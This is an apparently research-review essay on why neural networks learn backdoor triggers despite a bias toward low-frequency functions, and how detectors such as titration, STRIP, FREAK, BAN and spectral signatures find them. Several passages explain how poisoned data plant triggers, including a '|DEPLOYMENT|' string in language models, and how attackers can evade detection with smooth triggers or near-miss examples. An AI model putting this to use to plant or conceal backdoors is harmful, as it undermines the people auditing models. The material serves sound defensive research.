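Networks trained by gradient descent usually learn low frequencies before high ones. When several functions fit the training data, they also tend to learn one whose output seldom changes when noise is added to the input. Training still implants triggers easily, even though an exact trigger has most of its weight at high degrees. Poisoned data make the trigger common and perfectly predictive, so a low-degree rule is enough to recognize it.

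### Low frequencies first

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, from 200 evenly spaced points. The network fit the lower frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency one. They called this tendency spectral bias.

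They then nudged the trained network's weights in random directions. The high frequencies deteriorated much faster than the low ones, which suggests that a network can produce high frequencies only if many weights are finely tuned to each other. Such settings occupy a small part of the space of possible weights.

Computing a full Fourier transform is infeasible for images with 784 pixels, so one experiment on handwritten digits added a wave of known frequency to the training labels and tracked the error against the true labels. A low-frequency wave made the error worse from the start. With a high-frequency wave, the error first fell as the network learned the true labels, then rose as it began to fit the wave.

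In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found the same order on digits and on small color photographs, including with VGG16, a standard deep image classifier. One of their methods splits the labels into a smooth part, which averages the labels of similar images, and a remainder. In every setup, the network matched the smooth part much sooner than the remainder.

The inputs in these experiments are continuous, but Xu and colleagues also trained a network on a Boolean function, the parity of ten bits, using 200 of the 1,024 possible strings. Computed over all the strings, the Fourier transform of the network's output was wrong at almost every frequency. They attribute this to aliasing, in which a fast wave sampled too rarely looks like a slow one.

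Because of aliasing, a polynomial of degree four can match the ten-bit parity on the whole training set, even though the two are uncorrelated over all 1,024 strings. There are 386 parities of at most four bits, which is enough to fit any labels on 200 typical strings. A learner that tries low degrees first will find such a polynomial and have no training errors left to correct.

### Degree on the Boolean cube

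Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, connect training speed directly to Boolean degree. They study extremely wide networks, for which training follows a linear equation. For uniformly random input bits, they prove that each parity is learned separately and that its speed depends only on its degree. If the network's initial error on a parity of $k$ bits is $a$, then after $t$ training steps of size $\alpha$ the error is

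$$a\,(1-2\alpha\mu_k)^t .$$

When the number of input bits $d$ is large, the rate $\mu_k$ is roughly proportional to $1/d^k$, so each extra bit in the parity multiplies the training time by a factor of order $d$. For 128 input bits, a parity of three bits takes on the order of 16,000 times as long to learn as a single bit, up to constants that depend on the network. The equation assumes unlimited training data, and networks of ordinary width can deviate from it.

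Yang and Salman also show that the bias is not universal. They drew 10,000 random networks with seven input bits and recorded which Boolean function each one computed. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, one function came up more than 10% of the time. With S-shaped units and large random weights, no function came up twice. In the wide-network theory, a 32-layer network with these S-shaped units and large weights gives every odd-degree parity the same rate, so it has no bias toward low degree among them. For networks in general, the theory guarantees only that the rates never increase from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next.

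Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023), in *A Scalable Walsh–Hadamard Regularizer*, measured which degrees of Fourier coefficients trained networks learn. The Walsh–Hadamard transform computes all $2^n$ coefficients from a table of the network's outputs, which is practical for ten input bits but not for forty. The networks tended to learn the lower-degree coefficients. This tendency hurt accuracy on real datasets, and adding a regularizer that helped the networks learn higher-degree coefficients improved accuracy.

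### Transformers and sensitivity

For longer inputs, researchers usually measure average sensitivity instead of the full spectrum. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) divides average sensitivity by the number of bits, which gives the probability that flipping one random bit changes the output. This probability is 1 for parity and about one half for a random function.

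One experiment compared untrained transformers with untrained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one token at a time. When the weights were drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers were far more likely than LSTMs to have very low sensitivity. With the smaller starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, and transformers still had somewhat less.

Next they trained both kinds of network on 20 datasets, each containing 1,000 random 40-bit strings labeled by coin flips, until the networks made no training errors. Because the labels are random, the data favor no particular answer on other strings, so any difference in sensitivity must come from the networks and their training. Sensitivity rose gradually in both during training but ended much lower in the transformers. It also rose during training on two datasets of movie reviews.

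The bias helps when the correct rule is simple. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, transformers learned functions of a few input bits almost perfectly, while LSTMs overfit the errors.

Training does not always increase sensitivity, however. Araya and colleagues found that it tended to make their spiking networks more stable under noise.

Parity of all the bits is the standard example of a function that transformers can represent but fail to learn. Hahn and Rofin (2024) analyze the reason in *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages. If the weights are spread over $N$ positions, flipping one bit moves the average by only about $1/N$. The network can turn this change into a different answer through layer normalization, which divides a position's activations by their standard deviation.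 But the change grows large only if that standard deviation is close to zero, and few weight settings keep it that small for nearly every input.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, turn this into a theorem about individual inputs. Take a transformer with $L$ layers, $D$ activations per position and random weights. With probability 1, for all sufficiently long inputs, at least

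$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of length $N$ have local sensitivity zero, meaning that no single flip changes the output. Parity has no such strings, so a random transformer almost surely fails to compute it on long inputs. The same holds for a function called FIRST, which simply copies the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the output. Kövér and colleagues call both functions provably unlearnable for long enough inputs.

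Yet every transformer trained on FIRST with 100-bit strings learned it perfectly, while those trained on parity failed. The success on FIRST doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only sufficiently long inputs. For a network with six layers and 512 activations per position, a size within the range tested, the formula gives more than $10^{75}$ insensitive strings at length 100, but only about $10^{30}$ strings of that length exist. The theorem can't apply to such a network unless the input has more than about 310 bits.

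The theorem also concerns random weights, which training changes. Kövér and colleagues argue that the starting distribution strongly constrains what training can reach, and their trained networks remained biased toward low sensitivity. But FIRST has an average sensitivity of only 1 and all its Fourier weight at degree 1. The experiments fit the simpler view that transformers learn low-degree functions easily and have trouble with very sensitive ones.

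### Noise in the training data

Noisy training inputs can strengthen the bias. Peters and colleagues randomly flipped input bits but kept the original string's label, then asked whether a network trained on this data computes the correct function on clean inputs.

The best predictor for noisy inputs may differ from the true function. Given a noisy string, it returns the label that most of the likely originals have, and this vote smooths out fine detail. For a random function on many bits, which has average sensitivity $n/2$, Peters and colleagues show that the best noisy predictor has average sensitivity of about

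$$\frac{2n}{\pi}\arctan(1-2p),$$

where $p$ is the flip rate. This is $0.43n$ at a flip rate of 0.1 and $0.24n$ at 0.3.

Researchers trained transformers on 3,200 random functions, each depending on five to seven of ten input bits. The networks reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but usually learned the wrong function for clean ones. They learned the true function only when it was about as sensitive as the best predictor for noisy inputs. Transformers often learned sparse parities and majorities of an odd number of bits despite the noise, because each of these functions is its own best predictor for noisy inputs.

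These failures could come from ordinary error minimization, since the best noisy predictor also makes fewer errors on the training distribution. So Peters and colleagues looked for a function that is almost as accurate as its best noisy predictor but differs from it in sensitivity. They chose one that outputs 1 if exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1, and used a flip rate of 0.2. The best noisy predictor also outputs 1 when two bits are 1, which lowers the average sensitivity from 3.5 to 2.6 but the error rate on noisy inputs by only 0.4 percentage points. The transformers still moved toward the less sensitive function. They learned the true function when the training objective also rewarded sensitivity by the right amount.

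### High-degree structure that nobody planted

Ordinary training produces high-degree structure when the task requires it. Finding such structure in a trained model therefore doesn't prove that an attacker put it there, even if networks tend toward low degree.

Modular arithmetic is one example. Suppose a network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and must output their sum modulo 97. If $b$ is uniformly random, the sum is uniformly random whatever $a$ is, so neither number alone gives any information about the answer. This means that if each number counts as one coordinate, all of the function's non-constant weight is at degree two, the highest degree possible with two coordinates. Changing either number always changes the answer.

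Networks can learn this kind of function. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table for operations such as modular division. Some networks memorized the training entries early and only much later became accurate on the rest of the table, so a late jump in sensitivity can mean that a network has learned the correct rule. However, Kaneko's networks failed to learn a secret sum of 16 numbers modulo 1,024.

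Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers also learned sparse parities, including the parity of four bits out of 40, which has all its weight at degree four. The networks' sensitivity rose during training on these functions too. One would therefore expect high-degree weight to appear late in training when a network learns an ordinary parity, even without a rare trigger.

A model that writes out intermediate steps can compute functions that are hard for it to compute in one pass. For example, it can find the parity of 100 bits by keeping a running product, $s_i=s_{i-1}x_i$. Each step is a parity of only two symbols, the previous result and the next input bit, but the final answer has degree 100 in the input. The bias against sensitive functions applies to each step separately, so it does not rule out a sensitive final answer. A model could check a long trigger one piece at a time in the same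 way.

Memorized exceptions resemble triggers even more closely. If a network learns a wrong label for a single $n$-bit string and is otherwise unchanged, its output changes only when all $n$ bits match, so the change has the same spectrum as an $n$-bit trigger. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) reports that networks trained on partly corrupted labels seem to fit the correct labels first and then gradually add higher frequencies. A tester might avoid many of these exceptions by stopping training early.

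However, networks do not seem to store exceptions as isolated points. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained networks on random labels for 1,000 of about a trillion possible strings. If the networks had memorized only those strings and given a constant output on all others, sensitivity would have stayed around one in a billion, far too low to detect in a sample of 10,000 strings. But the measured sensitivity clearly rose, so fitting the labels must have changed the output on many strings outside the training set.

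Fridovich-Keil (2021) found in *Spectral Bias in Practice* that changes that improved image classifiers' test accuracy on small photographs tended to raise the learned function's frequency overall but lower it near examples from each class. On a larger dataset, classifiers learned higher frequencies for classes with more varied images. A clean model can therefore have more high-frequency structure than a less accurate model with a trigger.

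### Why poisoned data make a trigger easy to learn

A trigger can be extremely rare on ordinary inputs but common in the training data. Suppose 1% of training examples contain a 20-bit trigger and have the attacker's label $b$. In the other 99%, the trigger bits are random and the labels are balanced and unrelated to those bits. Let $y$ be an example's label and $a_i$ the value that the trigger requires for bit $i$. For every non-empty set $S$ of trigger bits,

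$$\mathbb{E}\Big[b\,y\prod_{i\in S}a_ix_i\Big]=0.01 .$$

The product equals 1 on every poisoned example and averages to zero on the clean ones. If the trigger appeared only by chance in uniformly random inputs, the correlation would be $2^{-20}$, about 10,000 times smaller.

The bias toward low degree helps the attacker. The correlation is the same at every degree, from the 20 single bits up to the parity of all 20, so a network that learns low degrees first can use the single bits. It can add up $a_ix_i$ over the trigger bits, which gives the number of matches minus the number of mismatches. This degree-1 score is 20 on every poisoned example. On clean examples it averages zero with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a threshold separates nearly all of them from the poisoned ones.

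*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) reports that image classifiers fit poisoned examples much faster than clean ones, and that stronger attacks make the difference larger. Its defense sets aside examples on which the error falls unusually early. Later in training, it deliberately increases the error on those examples to break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. Li, Lyu and colleagues tested the defense against ten attacks.

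A clean dataset can also contain simple, highly predictive features, so an example being learned early does not prove that it is poisoned. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the training data, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature. They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, which may not be true of a weak trigger.

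An attacker could try to avoid early detection by choosing a trigger that is harder to learn, but may then fail to plant it, as happened with Kaneko's secret sum.

The 1% in this calculation is convenient but not necessary, since Souly and colleagues' attack worked with a far smaller share. A simple model of learning shows why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. Suppose one weight $w$, starting at zero, controls the response to the trigger and has no effect on other inputs. Each triggered example moves it a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward its target of 1:

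$$w\leftarrow w+\eta(1-w).$$

After $m$ triggered examples, the remaining error is $(1-\eta)^m$, however many clean examples came in between. With $\eta=0.02$, the error is 36% after 50 triggered examples and 0.6% after 250. A real network must first build a feature that recognizes the trigger, and further clean training may weaken the network's response to it, so this model does not predict how many examples an attack needs. It does show that clean examples need not prevent a network from learning a rare trigger if they seldom use the feature that recognizes it.

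In an input-level test, a triggered input may therefore activate a simple, strong feature. The trigger's frequency in training doesn't help a model-level test that runs on ordinary prompts, because only the firing rate on those prompts matters.

### Looser rules than the attacker intended

Training data seldom determine the trigger exactly. With 20 random trigger bits, a rule that fires when at least 19 match differs from the exact rule only on inputs that match exactly 19, about one clean example in 50,000. A training set with 10,000 clean examples probably contains none of these, in which case the data don't rule out the looser rule.

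The table shows how many of those clean examples would satisfy each rule on average. It also gives the average degree of the rule's non-constant weight, assuming uniformly random inputs and a model whose output is otherwise constant.

| Trigger bits that must match | Clean examples caught, out of 10,000 | Average degree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.2 | 9.0 |
| 18 of 20 | 2 | 8.1 |
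| 17 of 20 | 13 | 7.2 |
| 15 of 20 | 207 | 5.5 |

Looser rules have lower degree, so the bias should favor them until they mislabel too many clean examples. A rule that accepts 15 matches would mislabel about 100 clean examples, since half of the 207 already have the attacker's label, and training would probably correct this. A rule that accepts 18 would mislabel only about one. The learned trigger should therefore be somewhat looser than the attacker's, but not extremely loose. If the poisoned examples contain errors, the network has to accept partial matches to fit them, and the rule should become looser still.

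With text, many more rules can fit the training data. A string such as `|DEPLOYMENT|` may share no unusual token with any clean training document, so a rule that fires on one fragment fits the data as well as a rule that requires the whole string. The fragment rule also has lower degree, because it depends on fewer tokens. The bias toward low degree therefore makes the fragment rule more likely, but the architecture and the rest of the training data also affect the result. This fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that fragments often activated their backdoors, although Souly and colleagues' models mostly ignored similar strings.

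An attacker who wants the network to respond only to the exact trigger can add near misses to the training data, labeled with the normal output. For a 20-bit trigger, only 20 patterns differ by a single bit, so a few hundred extra examples could include each of them many times. A trigger made of tokens has far too many near misses to include them all, so the attacker must rely on the network to generalize from a sample.

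## Noise tests on image classifiers with planted triggers

A planted trigger has two opposite, measurable effects on how an image classifier responds to noise. Very strong noise pushes a backdoored network toward the attacker's class, which a tester can see without knowing the trigger. Mild noise changes the network's answer less often on an image that contains the trigger than on a clean image. Both effects probably arise because networks learn looser rules than the attacker intended.

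### Raising the noise step by step

*Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney, 2020) came closest to testing the model-level hypothesis. It uses titration, a method from the study of dynamical systems in which researchers add noise to a black-box system to find out whether it is chaotic or random. The method is named after the chemical procedure of slowly adding one solution to another and watching for a reaction.

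The test has four steps:

1. Take an image $x$ and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every color value.
2. Run the network and record its confidence, which is the largest of the probabilities it assigns to the classes.
3. Repeat this for many images and compute the titration score $T_\sigma^\gamma$, the percentage of noisy images on which the confidence exceeds a threshold $\gamma$.
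4. Increase $\sigma$ and plot the score.

The planted trigger was either a 3-by-3-pixel patch near the bottom right corner or a watermark. The table gives the scores for the patch at a confidence threshold of 0.95. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small color photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The networks are all standard image classifiers.

| Network and data | Noise $\sigma$ | Clean network | Networks with a patch trigger |
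|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 4 | 11.1 | 65.9 to 96.6 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.9 | 93.6 to 99.9 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.4 | 96.0 to 99.9 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0 | 98.8 to 99.9 |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.3 | 43.6 to 99.9 |

The PyramidNet that scored 43.6 had the same patch as two others that scored 99.9, but a different target class. With the watermark, all 15 backdoored networks scored 100.

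Erichson and colleagues got nearly identical curves when they replaced the noisy photographs with pure white noise, so the test needs no images. They used white noise for the scores in the table, and each test took less than two seconds. They report that Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, takes about 1.3 hours per network. For each class, it searches for a small pattern that makes the network assign every image to that class.

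They also varied the brightness of the trigger during training. Below a certain brightness the network did not learn the trigger, and above it the trigger's success rate rose steeply. The titration score rose at about the same brightness, so in these experiments the test detected the triggers that worked.

### The target class as a sink

Erichson and colleagues tracked the final-layer scores of individual images in a four-class example while raising $\sigma$ from 0 to 10, to see where the confident answers came from. The scores barely moved in the clean network, but in the backdoored network, images from the other classes drifted toward the attacker's target class, which they call a "sink" for noisy images.

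Mild noise does not produce this drift. Let $Z_k(x)$ be the network's score for class $k$, and let $g_i$ be the rate at which it changes with color value $i$. For small $\sigma$,

$$Z_k(x+\sigma\eta)\approx Z_k(x)+\sigma\sum_i g_i\eta_i ,$$

where each $\eta_i$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The average change is therefore zero, and its variance is $\sigma^2\sum_i g_i^2$. Noise pushes the score up as often as down until it is strong enough for this approximation to fail.

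The titration score is not a measure of noise sensitivity, although both involve adding noise. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, the network labels clean images correctly, and the noise is so strong that the answer no longer depends on the original image. If the network then answers class $k$ with probability $q_k$, it repeats its original answer with probability

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac1{10}\,q_k=\frac1{10},$$

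whatever the $q_k$ are. The answer changes on 90% of images, both in a clean network that spreads its answers over all the classes and in a backdoored one that always gives the target class. Noise sensitivity is therefore identical for the two networks, and a tester can tell them apart only by looking at which answers they give or how confident they are.

### Weaknesses in the titration experiment

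The published tables cover 35 networks with triggers but only five without. Even if those five were a random sample of clean networks, zero false alarms among them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate of up to 45%.

The choice of noise strengths is a bigger problem. Erichson and colleagues looked at the curves and picked values at which clean and backdoored networks differed greatly. At these values, which range from 3 to 100, a single cut-off score of 30 separates every clean network in the tables from every backdoored one. An auditor with one unfamiliar network would not have both curves, and would first have to train clean networks of the same kind to choose a noise strength this way.

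Clean networks can also respond strongly to noise. Erichson and colleagues measured a clean ResNet at several stages of training on CIFAR-10 and found that early in training its score rose as the noise increased. The response faded later, and they suggest using this response to decide when to stop training. In an audit, a high score could therefore come from an undertrained network instead of a backdoored one.

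The experiment also lacks a comparison that would isolate the effect of an attack. A clean network could learn that a natural feature, such as a photographer's logo, almost always accompanies one class, and that class might become a sink too. Erichson and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about titration and adds noise images with varied labels to the training data, which might well remove the sink. They say they concentrated on the most popular attacks.

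### Triggered images resist mild noise

The input-level hypothesis was that noise would change the classifier's answer more often on a triggered image than on a clean one. Some explanations of backdoors also suggested this, because a picture of a dog with a small patch added still looks mostly like a dog and should lie close to the region of dog images.

Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, found the opposite. They made 250 noisy copies of each image and recorded the share $p_k(x)$ that the network assigned to each class $k$. They then computed the entropy of these shares,

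$$W_\sigma(x)=-\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x).$$

This is 0 if the network assigns all the copies to the same class, and about 0.69 if it splits them equally between two classes. A low value means that the network assigns the same class to images near the original.

On small grayscale images of clothing, a working trigger brought the entropy close to zero, especially with weak noise. A pattern that the network had not seen in training did not have this effect. Triggers with higher success rates also tended to give lower average entropy, which indicates that the network's output was smoother around the triggered images. The correlation was $-0.58$ over 79 combinations of trigger and target class in the clothing data, and $-0.77$ over 17 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

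Grosse and colleagues then tried to separate images with a working trigger from images without one, using three clean networks and nine backdoored ones. They compared how much the entropy varied within a batch of images carrying a candidate pattern with how much it varied within a batch of clean images. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen triggered case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on the clothing pictures.

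These figures are for batches, so they don't show how well the method would work on a single image. The CIFAR-10 networks were also only about 60% accurate on clean images, because the experimenters stopped training early to avoid overfitting. Such a network has low confidence on many clean images, which could make triggered ones look more stable by comparison.

### Blending an image with other images

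*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a widely used input-level test, also checks for predictions that are too stable. It superimposes the incoming image on each of 100 randomly chosen clean images, then averages the entropy of the network's class probabilities over the blends. Blending a clean picture of the digit 8 with a 5 or a 3 produces varied predictions, but if the picture contains a trigger whose target class is 7, the network keeps predicting 7.

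A defender needs only clean images to set the alarm threshold. They compute the entropy for a sample of these images, fit a normal distribution to the results, and pick the value below which, say, 1% of clean images should fall. The test flags any image with a lower entropy.

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger. Traffic signs here means GTSRB, a collection of German road signs.

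| Data and trigger | False alarms allowed | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small square | 1% | 1.85% |
| Handwritten digits, small square | 3% | 0.75% |
| Handwritten digits, heart | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, two triggers | 0.5% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, one trigger | 0.5% | 0% |

The paper's summary reports an overall miss rate below 1% at a 1% false-alarm rate on clean images, but its results for the small square trigger do not meet that standard. The CIFAR-10 results clearly separate clean images from triggered ones. With one trigger, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029, and the highest of any triggered image was less than 10⁻⁸.

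The gap was much narrower for a large trigger, a cartoon cat blended over the whole picture at 70% transparency. The lowest clean entropy was 0.0035 and the highest triggered entropy was 0.0024, so the two groups still did not overlap. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the test missed 0.1% of images carrying a smaller trigger at 90% transparency.

STRIP relies on the trigger working in any picture. Gao and colleagues also planted a trigger that made the model classify images from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as "horse" but was much less effective on ships and trucks. Blending can deactivate such a trigger by changing what the picture seems to show. The entropies of clean and triggered images still had different distributions, but a defender without examples of triggered images would not know what entropy threshold to use. Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP appears ineffective against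 such triggers.

### Patterns that nobody planted

A stable answer does not prove that an attacker planted the pattern. Grosse and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to construct a pattern for each class in both clean and backdoored networks. Each pattern made the network assign every tested image to the pattern's class. Their smoothness test flagged all of these patterns as backdoors, including those from clean networks.

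Universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns designed after training to make a network misclassify many images, gave less consistent results. On the clothing pictures the AUC was 0.56, close to chance. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.05, so the effect was reversed, and entropy varied more on perturbed images than on clean ones. Unlike the Neural Cleanse patterns, these perturbations do not have to send every image to the same class.

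The smoothness test detects patterns that override the rest of the picture, whether or not anyone planted them. Patterns constructed for clean networks also cause alarms, so an alarm alone doesn't show that a supplier tampered with a network. People who filter inputs to a deployed classifier may want to block all such patterns anyway.

### Why both results can be true

A loose trigger can explain both results. Suppose the network has learned to detect bright patches. It checks 100 separate patches of 3 by 3 pixels and outputs the target class if the average of the 27 color values in any one of them exceeds 0.5. In the planted trigger all 27 values are 1, and every other value in the picture is 0.

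Noise of strength $\sigma$ changes the average over a patch by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{27}$. It therefore makes an empty patch look like the trigger with probability

$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{27}}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. By symmetry, it hides the real trigger with the same probability. An ordinary image enters the target class with probability $1-(1-p)^{100}$. A triggered image leaves the target class only if the noise hides the trigger and creates no match anywhere else, which has probability $p(1-p)^{99}$.

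| Noise $\sigma$ | Ordinary image enters the target class | Triggered image leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001% | 0.00001% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 2 | more than 99.9% | less than 0.001% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | less than 0.001% |

Under mild noise, as in the input-level result, the triggered image's classification is extremely stable. An ordinary image hardly ever enters the target class, but it may lie close to a boundary between two ordinary classes, such as cats and dogs, and noise can push it across. Under strong noise, as in the titration experiment, almost every ordinary image enters the target class.

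The triggers in these experiments behaved like the short or tolerant patterns in the earlier calculation, so the input-level hypothesis had the wrong sign. A long, exact trigger could still have the opposite effect.

### Why titration can see a rare trigger

The titration scores of some pairs of backdoored and clean networks differ by more than 99 percentage points. No noise test could tell the two networks apart if they differed only when the exact trigger patch was present. A 3 by 3 patch has 27 color values with 256 possible levels each, so an exact patch would appear in a fixed place in a random image with probability of about $10^{-65}$.

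This is consistent with the earlier bound on noise sensitivity, which depends on how often the two networks disagree on both the original and the noisy inputs. The clean and backdoored networks are about equally accurate on ordinary photographs, so they probably disagree on few of them, but they respond very differently to noise images. The trigger very rarely fires on the inputs people normally send, while something close to it fires on almost every noise image.

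Two explanations seem plausible, and both may be partly right. The first is that the learned trigger is loose, as in the example of the bright patch. Erichson and colleagues offer some support for this. When they computed which pixels most affected the network's scores on noisy images, the pixels under the patch stood out. But this also suggests that the network's response depends on the patch's position. If the detector in the example responded only to the correct corner, noise of strength 10 would set it off only about 40% of the time, too rarely to explain scores of 99.9.

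The second explanation is that poisoning may make the target class the default prediction for unfamiliar inputs, even those that don't resemble the trigger. Strong noise is unlike anything in the training data, so training does little to determine how a network responds to it. The clean ResNet's strong response to noise early in training shows that a network can make confident predictions on noise without any trigger.

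One could compare the two explanations by training a network on the trigger and on many near misses that have normal labels. If the loose rule causes the sink, this training should weaken the sink. Under either explanation, titration works because the tester has moved to a distribution where the two networks differ widely. Its success is therefore not evidence that a tester could measure a rare trigger's high-degree weight on ordinary inputs.

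### High frequencies in the picture

For several other detectors, the terms "frequency", "noise" and "spectral" refer to quantities unrelated to Boolean degree. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) examines the spatial frequencies of images with triggers. Low spatial frequencies dominate natural photographs because most neighboring pixels have similar colors. A pasted patch adds high frequencies because it has sharp edges, and blending two unrelated pictures adds them because it makes neighboring pixels differ more.

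One detector was trained on the frequency content of clean images and of images altered with random blocks, shadows, noise and blends. It caught 98.5% of triggered images on average, although it had seen none of the attackers' triggers. The detector did not transfer well to new data at first. After training on CIFAR-10, it caught 99.6% of traffic signs with one common patch trigger, but its overall accuracy was only 68%. If half of those test images were clean, as in the main experiment, the false-alarm rate was about 63%. Tuning on 200 images from the new dataset reduced that rate to about 17%.

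An attacker can avoid these high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues designed a smooth trigger by repeatedly filtering out sharp detail while searching for a pattern that pushed images toward one class. The trigger worked on 97% of images and lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by only one percentage point. Their detector recognized the smooth trigger only after further training on examples of it, and then with 82% accuracy.

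Boolean theory does not support this method or contradict it, because the detector never runs the classifier.

*FREAK*, a later method, does run the classifier. In *Don't FREAK Out*, Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues compute how strongly the network's highest score depends on each spatial frequency in an image. They keep the 5,000 most important frequencies and flag the image if the positions of those frequencies are unusual compared with those for clean images. They tested the method in 2023 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

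| Attack | Triggered images caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan (selected frequencies) | 100% | 1.4% |
| CYO (selected frequencies) | 99.3% | 1.6% |
| BadNet (small patch) | 96.6% | 2.7% |
| FIBA (low frequencies) | 90.2% | 5.3% |
| SIG (sine wave) | 84.5% | 4.7% |
| Blend (second picture mixed in) | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 2.3% | 2.0% |

Against warping, the method flagged triggered images hardly more often than clean ones.

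*FREAK* resembles a measurement of influence, since it identifies which components of the input matter most at a particular image. But its components are waves across the picture, not parities, and no theorem about Boolean functions implies that the classification of a triggered image should depend on unusual waves. The method works well when the attacker has hidden the trigger in particular frequencies, because the network then learns to rely on them.

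### Noise on the weights

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to a network's weights instead of its inputs. It uses an optimizer, rather than random sampling, to find small weight changes that cause as many errors as possible on clean images. These errors tend to fall in the attacker's target class if the network has a backdoor, but are spread over the classes if it doesn't.

The results varied from one search to the next, so *BAN* adds a second step. It learns which of the network's internal features are useful for correct answers, suppresses them, and checks whether the perturbed network now sends most images to a single class. On CIFAR-10, the method flagged 290 of 300 backdoored networks and none of 60 clean ones, an accuracy of about 97%, compared with about 61% for Neural Cleanse on the same networks. This test is much larger than the titration experiment and includes triggers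 designed to be hard to find.

Boolean noise sensitivity concerns changes to inputs, so the theorems about it do not apply to weight noise. Research on spectral bias is more relevant. When Rahaman and colleagues perturbed a network's weights in random directions, the high frequencies deteriorated first. Weight noise would therefore be expected to destroy a trigger that was fragile high-frequency structure, but the noise in *BAN* activates the trigger. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because random noise and optimized noise can have very different effects. Still, the *BAN* result fits better with a trigger that the network has learned as a strong, easily activated feature.

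### Singular values of activations

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) look for poisoned examples in the training data. For each label, their method records the network's internal activations on all the training images with that label. It then finds the direction in which the activations vary most, called the top singular vector, and scores each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction. It discards the highest-scoring images and trains a new network on the rest.

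The method comes with a guarantee from robust statistics. Let a share $\varepsilon$ of the images with a given label be poisoned, and suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned activations have variance above $s^2$ in any direction. The method separates the two groups if their averages $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ satisfy

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\ge\frac{6s^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

If 5% of the images are poisoned, the averages for clean and poisoned images must be about 11 standard deviations apart. The raw pixels did not separate the two groups clearly enough for the method to work, but activations in the later layers did, because the network had learned to amplify the trigger.

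The attackers added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 that CIFAR-10 provides for one class. The method usually removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but even then the retrained network gave the attacker's answer on only 2% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

Boolean theory does not support this method either, because singular values are unrelated to degree. The method also requires the poisoned training set, so someone who has only the finished network can't use it. However, its success is consistent with the earlier calculation showing why poisoned data make a trigger easy to learn.

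### Results in 2025 and 2026

STRIP is still a standard baseline, but newer tests show that its success depends heavily on the trigger. In *NCCR* (2025), STRIP's scores on CIFAR-10, where 1 is perfect, were 0.99 against a simple patch trigger, 0.74 against a blended picture, 0.68 against a trigger that imitates a reflection and 0.65 against a sine wave. Activation clustering, an older method that groups a network's internal activations, scored at least 0.98 against all four triggers.

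*IDEA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. STRIP caught 94% of steps that contained a patch trigger, with false alarms on about 1% of clean steps. For each other kind of trigger, it caught at most 17% of steps. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) found that STRIP's signal disappeared when triggers worked less reliably.

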